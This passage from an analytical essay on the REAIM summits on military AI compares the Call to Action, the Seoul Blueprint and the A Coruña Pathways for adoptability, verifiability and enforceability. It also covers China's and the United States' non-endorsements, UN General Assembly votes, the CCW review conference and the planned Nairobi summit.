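Sweijs and Romansky offer a way to assess a non-binding text without first deciding whether a treaty would be better. They argue that three conditions help a norm spread. A norm is adoptable if the most important states can accept it, given their interests and values. It is verifiable if others can establish whether a state complies, through inspections or looser means such as monitoring by outside groups. It is enforceable if there are ways to secure compliance, such as public condemnation, export controls and demands for reparation. Sweijs and Romansky applied these conditions to broad groups of norms, but they can also be used to assess single paragraphs of a text.

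In paragraph 6, the endorsers say they will work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. Fifty-seven states accepted this commitment, but verifying it is much harder than adopting it. A signed strike order does not show whether the commander could judge the software's recommendation. Outsiders may not know that a force used AI, because the software need not change how a system looks, and operators can switch it off or update it after an inspection.

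Enforcement of paragraph 6 is equally doubtful. Existing rules on war crimes and state responsibility already apply to unlawful strikes, and the paragraph adds nothing to them. It also does not specify how responsibility is divided among the developer, the ministry that bought the system and the officer who used it. Sweijs and Romansky conclude that such norms will remain difficult to verify and enforce until states set stricter criteria for each of these actors.

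The result is more mixed for paragraph 14, in which the endorsers promote the exchange of good practices and lessons learnt. Governments can easily share published policies but are less likely to share test failures, which would show rivals where their systems are weak. Sweijs and Romansky therefore expect exchanges mainly within blocs, such as between China and Russia or among the members of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Outsiders can count workshops and published strategies but cannot tell what a government withheld. The endorsers set no penalty for sharing nothing, though a state that does so may receive little in return.

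Both paragraphs were easy to adopt, probably in part because nobody could check or enforce them closely. If so, any attempt to make them easier to check or enforce risks making them harder to adopt.

### What each side expects

Sweijs and Romansky think the risk is worth taking. They argue that laying foundations first has historically made later agreement easier. Sweijs is not neutral, since he advises the secretariat of the Global Commission that Hoekstra announced at the summit. But their argument draws on an established theory in political science. In this theory, promoters first propose a norm, then a critical number of important states accept it and others follow, and eventually governments act on it as a matter of course. If the Call was the first step in such a process, later texts should contain clearer definitions and duties, and most of the original endorsers, including the United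 States and China, should stay involved.

If the campaigners are right that powerful states endorsed the Call because doing so required no sacrifice, those states will keep later texts equally weak or refuse to endorse stronger ones. Sweijs and Romansky themselves describe "norm signalling", in which a government professes a norm to improve its reputation but does not change its behaviour. They also expect today's decisions to shape later policy. If so, an early text may lead to firmer rules, or it may get governments used to deciding for themselves what "responsible" means.

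Later summits can test both expectations. Firmer texts endorsed by the same major powers would support the defenders, while a series of equally vague texts would support the campaigners. A firmer text that the United States and China refused to endorse would weaken the Dutch government's position more than that of Human Rights Watch, which was already prepared to go ahead without them.

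## The Seoul Blueprint and what followed

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. To involve more countries, the organisers had spent the first half of that year holding workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago and an online meeting for Europe and North America. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, valued these consultations mainly because they gave smaller and poorer countries a chance to work out their own positions. Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom joined the Netherlands and South Korea as co-hosts. The organisers again did not invite Russia.

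South Korea's foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Sixty-one countries endorsed the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, by the end of the summit. A year later, the Global Commission (GC REAIM) that Hoekstra had announced in The Hague put the total at 63 in *Responsible by Design* (2025). Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that roughly 30 other governments sent a representative but did not back the text.

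### A more specific text

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs, five fewer than the Call to Action, but covers several subjects that the Call left out.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | International law in general | The UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "as applicable" (7) |
| Uses that deserve special attention | None | Weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations (4) |
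| Role of humans | Responsibility (6) and oversight (12) | Responsibility that can never pass to machines, and "human judgement and control over the use of force" (9) |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use (5) |
| Legal review | None | Encouragement to develop effective procedures (11) |
| Testing | A warning about adoption without enough testing (8) | A commitment to discuss test protocols and other measures (10) |
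| Data | Lawful handling, with protection and quality controls from early design (10) | A need for further discussion of data governance (17) |

Campaigners had complained that the Call did not address weapons and used the word "oversight" where they wanted "control". The Blueprint's wording partly answers both complaints. Its nuclear clause also revives the guideline that the United States dropped from its Political Declaration in 2023.

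But the endorsers still promised little. In paragraph 10 they commit to "engaging in further discussions" about testing, national oversight and accountability. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the Blueprint set out what kind of risk assessments states should make, but no paragraph does this. The Blueprint is also vaguer about data than the Call.

Harjani counted legal reviews among the Blueprint's most promising subjects, but he saw practical obstacles. Few countries have the staff and expertise to review new weapons, and Article 36 does not specify how to do it. A general-purpose technology such as AI is also harder to isolate for review than a missile. He regretted that the Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no money and no institution, and suggested that each co-host lead a working group on one subject. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR defended the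 slow pace, telling Lee that many countries might not engage at all if the process went "too fast, too soon".

### China declines

China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministers' meeting, but it did not endorse the Blueprint. Its reasons are unclear. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

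China evidently could accept the idea behind the nuclear clause, although that headline suggests the clause was the obstacle. Two months later, the Chinese and American presidents agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should make decisions on using nuclear weapons. China may still have disliked having such a clause in a text that others had drafted.

Other passages may have mattered more, though this is guesswork. In paragraph 6, the endorsers want robust measures to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. China, already subject to American export controls on advanced chips, could have read that as support for them. In paragraph 19, the endorsers acknowledge the American Political Declaration, which China had not joined. The same paragraph refers to several UN bodies, and Jian Tan had urged governments in 2023 to work through the United Nations. China therefore declined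 to endorse the Blueprint even though it contained more of what China had publicly asked for than the Call did.

### A Coruña without either power

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, some months later than the organisers had planned. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed the outcome document, the Pathways to Action, by the close, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number had reached 40 by 26 February, when Harjani and Mei Ching Liu published RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 states, 28 of them European. Neither the United States nor China is on it. (Dawn's report wrongly implies that China had stayed out in 2023 as well.)

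REAIM's Pathways to Action has 28 paragraphs, most of which concern practice. The endorsers invite states and others to test systems against defined uses, conduct legal reviews, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting and consider risk assessments before deployment. They suggest that each government appoint a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. They also propose voluntary exchanges of information, visits to facilities and crisis-communication arrangements between states.

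In paragraph 11 they also warn that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking that it is reliable and secure. They mention artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most intellectual tasks, and "even" artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. They don't say what an armed force should do if that happens.

The verbs in the Pathways are firmer than in 2023, but they all follow the phrase "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", so "conduct legal reviews" is only an invitation. The Pathways are more practical than the Blueprint but omit some of the language that treaty supporters cared about most. They drop the Blueprint's nuclear clause and its reference to human control over the use of force, keeping only human "judgement" and "involvement".

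Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the war in Ukraine, disputes over regulating technology companies and fears that the United States might annex Greenland. It adds that the process had lost momentum because of the delay. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restraining themselves while their adversaries do not.

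Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, gave as a reason that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Her account fits the view that states endorsed the Call because it required so little of them. But detail cannot be the whole explanation, because almost 60 states had endorsed the more detailed American Declaration. Timing also matters, because the United States endorsed the Blueprint under one administration and declined the Pathways under another, which had changed American policy on international AI rules in general.

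Some observers thought governments had shifted their attention to the United Nations. RSIS disagrees because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions as a complement to the summits. That shows what the sponsors intended, but another country with a small foreign ministry could still have decided that one process was enough.

### Buying a system that proposes targets

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy software that combines drone video with intercepted communications and proposes targets to an artillery headquarters, where an officer approves or rejects each one.

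If the ministry followed only the Call, it could buy the software much as it buys any other. It would have said it will work to keep humans responsible for decisions, so it would need to know who answers for a strike. It should train the officer to understand the software's limits and check the quality of the training data. The Call warns about adopting AI without enough testing, but the ministry could decide for itself what counts as enough.

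The Blueprint would make the purchase harder to treat as routine, because it lists decision-support systems for combat among its high-impact uses. The endorsers also say in paragraph 9 that personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. The contract could then require a supplier whose software gave only a score for each building to add the evidence behind it, such as the images and messages that raised the score. Testing and legal review would still be matters for the ministry to discuss and develop.

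The Pathways would give the ministry something closer to a procurement checklist. It would write test requirements into the contract and limit the software to the uses it had been tested for, so a system that had passed tests on vehicles in open desert would need new ones before the army used it to find people in a city. Before deployment, the ministry would consider a risk assessment and plan to update it as conditions changed. The officer would complete a familiarisation phase before using the software in operations. After a mistaken strike, investigators could consult the audit trail to see what the software had proposed and who had approved it.

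The Pathways are less clear about the legal review. They refer to reviews of "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI", and the ministry could argue that software that only gives advice is none of these. Critics could answer that a new way of choosing targets is a method of warfare.

None of the three documents sets a minimum time for a decision. If the software proposes sixty targets an hour, the officer has one minute for each. Paragraph 12 of the Pathways insists that such systems should "support, not replace" human judgement and names training and fatigue as factors to consider, but the ministry decides whether one minute is enough. A good audit trail would at least record how long the officer spent on each target. This makes the Pathways easier to verify than the Call, mainly for the ministry's own inspectors. Foreign governments and campaigners would not see the records,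 since the Pathways encourage the sharing only of policies and methods, and only where national security allows.

### The Global Commission's advice

Some of this practical content matches the advice in *Responsible by Design*, which the Global Commission published in September 2025. Byung-se Yun chaired the Commission, and its 17 other members included Stuart Russell, who had doubted at The Hague that armed forces would use AI responsibly. The central idea of *Responsible by Design* is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, instead of checking for it at the end. The Pathways adopt this "responsible by design" approach in paragraph 9.

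By RSIS's reading, states took up two of the Commission's five core recommendations. They accepted that law and ethical principles should guide military AI, and that national policies should secure human responsibility throughout a system's life. They left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons use, a permanent international dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes the last two omissions to the cost of running new bodies. Paragraph 24 of the Pathways comes close to an expert network, with regional centres of excellence and "knowledge-sharing hubs" but no central body to coordinate them.

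RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. This explanation is incomplete, since the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan had all endorsed the Blueprint, including its nuclear clause, less than two years earlier. They may have objected to the Commission's call for a binding agreement, although the Commission added that national declarations could serve the same purpose. Even so, the Pathways could have repeated the non-binding sentence from Seoul.

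### Votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly soon after the Seoul summit, with Kenya in the core group. Their first resolution, 79/239, encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and risks and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, points out that the resulting report was the Secretary-General's first on military AI.

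The second resolution, 80/58, arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. This time the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

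Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, and links its change of position to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would begin a move towards centralised global governance, and called American practice the "gold standard" for military AI.

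The resolution created no regulator and no rules, so the American objection was to where the talks might lead. That worry had some basis, since participants in Geneva later discussed a binding ban, among other options. But the delegation also said it welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, yet the United States declined to endorse its text in A Coruña two months later. One possible reason is that paragraph 3 of the Pathways document takes note of both UN resolutions. Otherwise, the stated objection to UN control does not explain that decision.

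The Assembly also voted, by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. France and the United Kingdom voted against, as did the United States and Russia. The resolution covered whole command and communications systems, whereas the Blueprint's clause covered only actions critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. This difference may explain why France and the United Kingdom could accept the clause but oppose the resolution. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

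*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the Geneva talks of 15 to 17 June 2026 as the first UN gathering on military AI and reports that the United States did not attend. Many participants warned that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for human judgement. Their proposals ranged from a ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the participants agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked governments to prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly that autumn. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to give the First Committee a factual summary of the talks.

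The UN resolutions have drawn far broader support than the summit texts. 167 states voted for resolution 80/58, while 45 endorsed the Pathways. However, it is easier for a state to vote for three days of talks than to endorse audit trails and incident reporting.

### The weapons conference and the next summit

Talks on autonomous weapons continued separately under the CCW, whose parties held their seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries proposed beginning negotiations, but the conference only extended the talks to 2028. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement"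 but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

Four of the seven countries that wanted negotiations, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, had endorsed the Pathways nine months earlier. Austria had not endorsed the Call in 2023. The four countries' support for both the Pathways and negotiations counts against the fear that a non-binding text on responsible AI draws governments away from a treaty, at least for states already committed to one.

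Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. In February 2026, RSIS was unsure whether there would be another summit, and advised any future host to concentrate on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing a new outcome document. When Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced the summit that June, he promised a similar focus on "practical implementation", including training and help for institutions not yet ready to manage military AI (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*).
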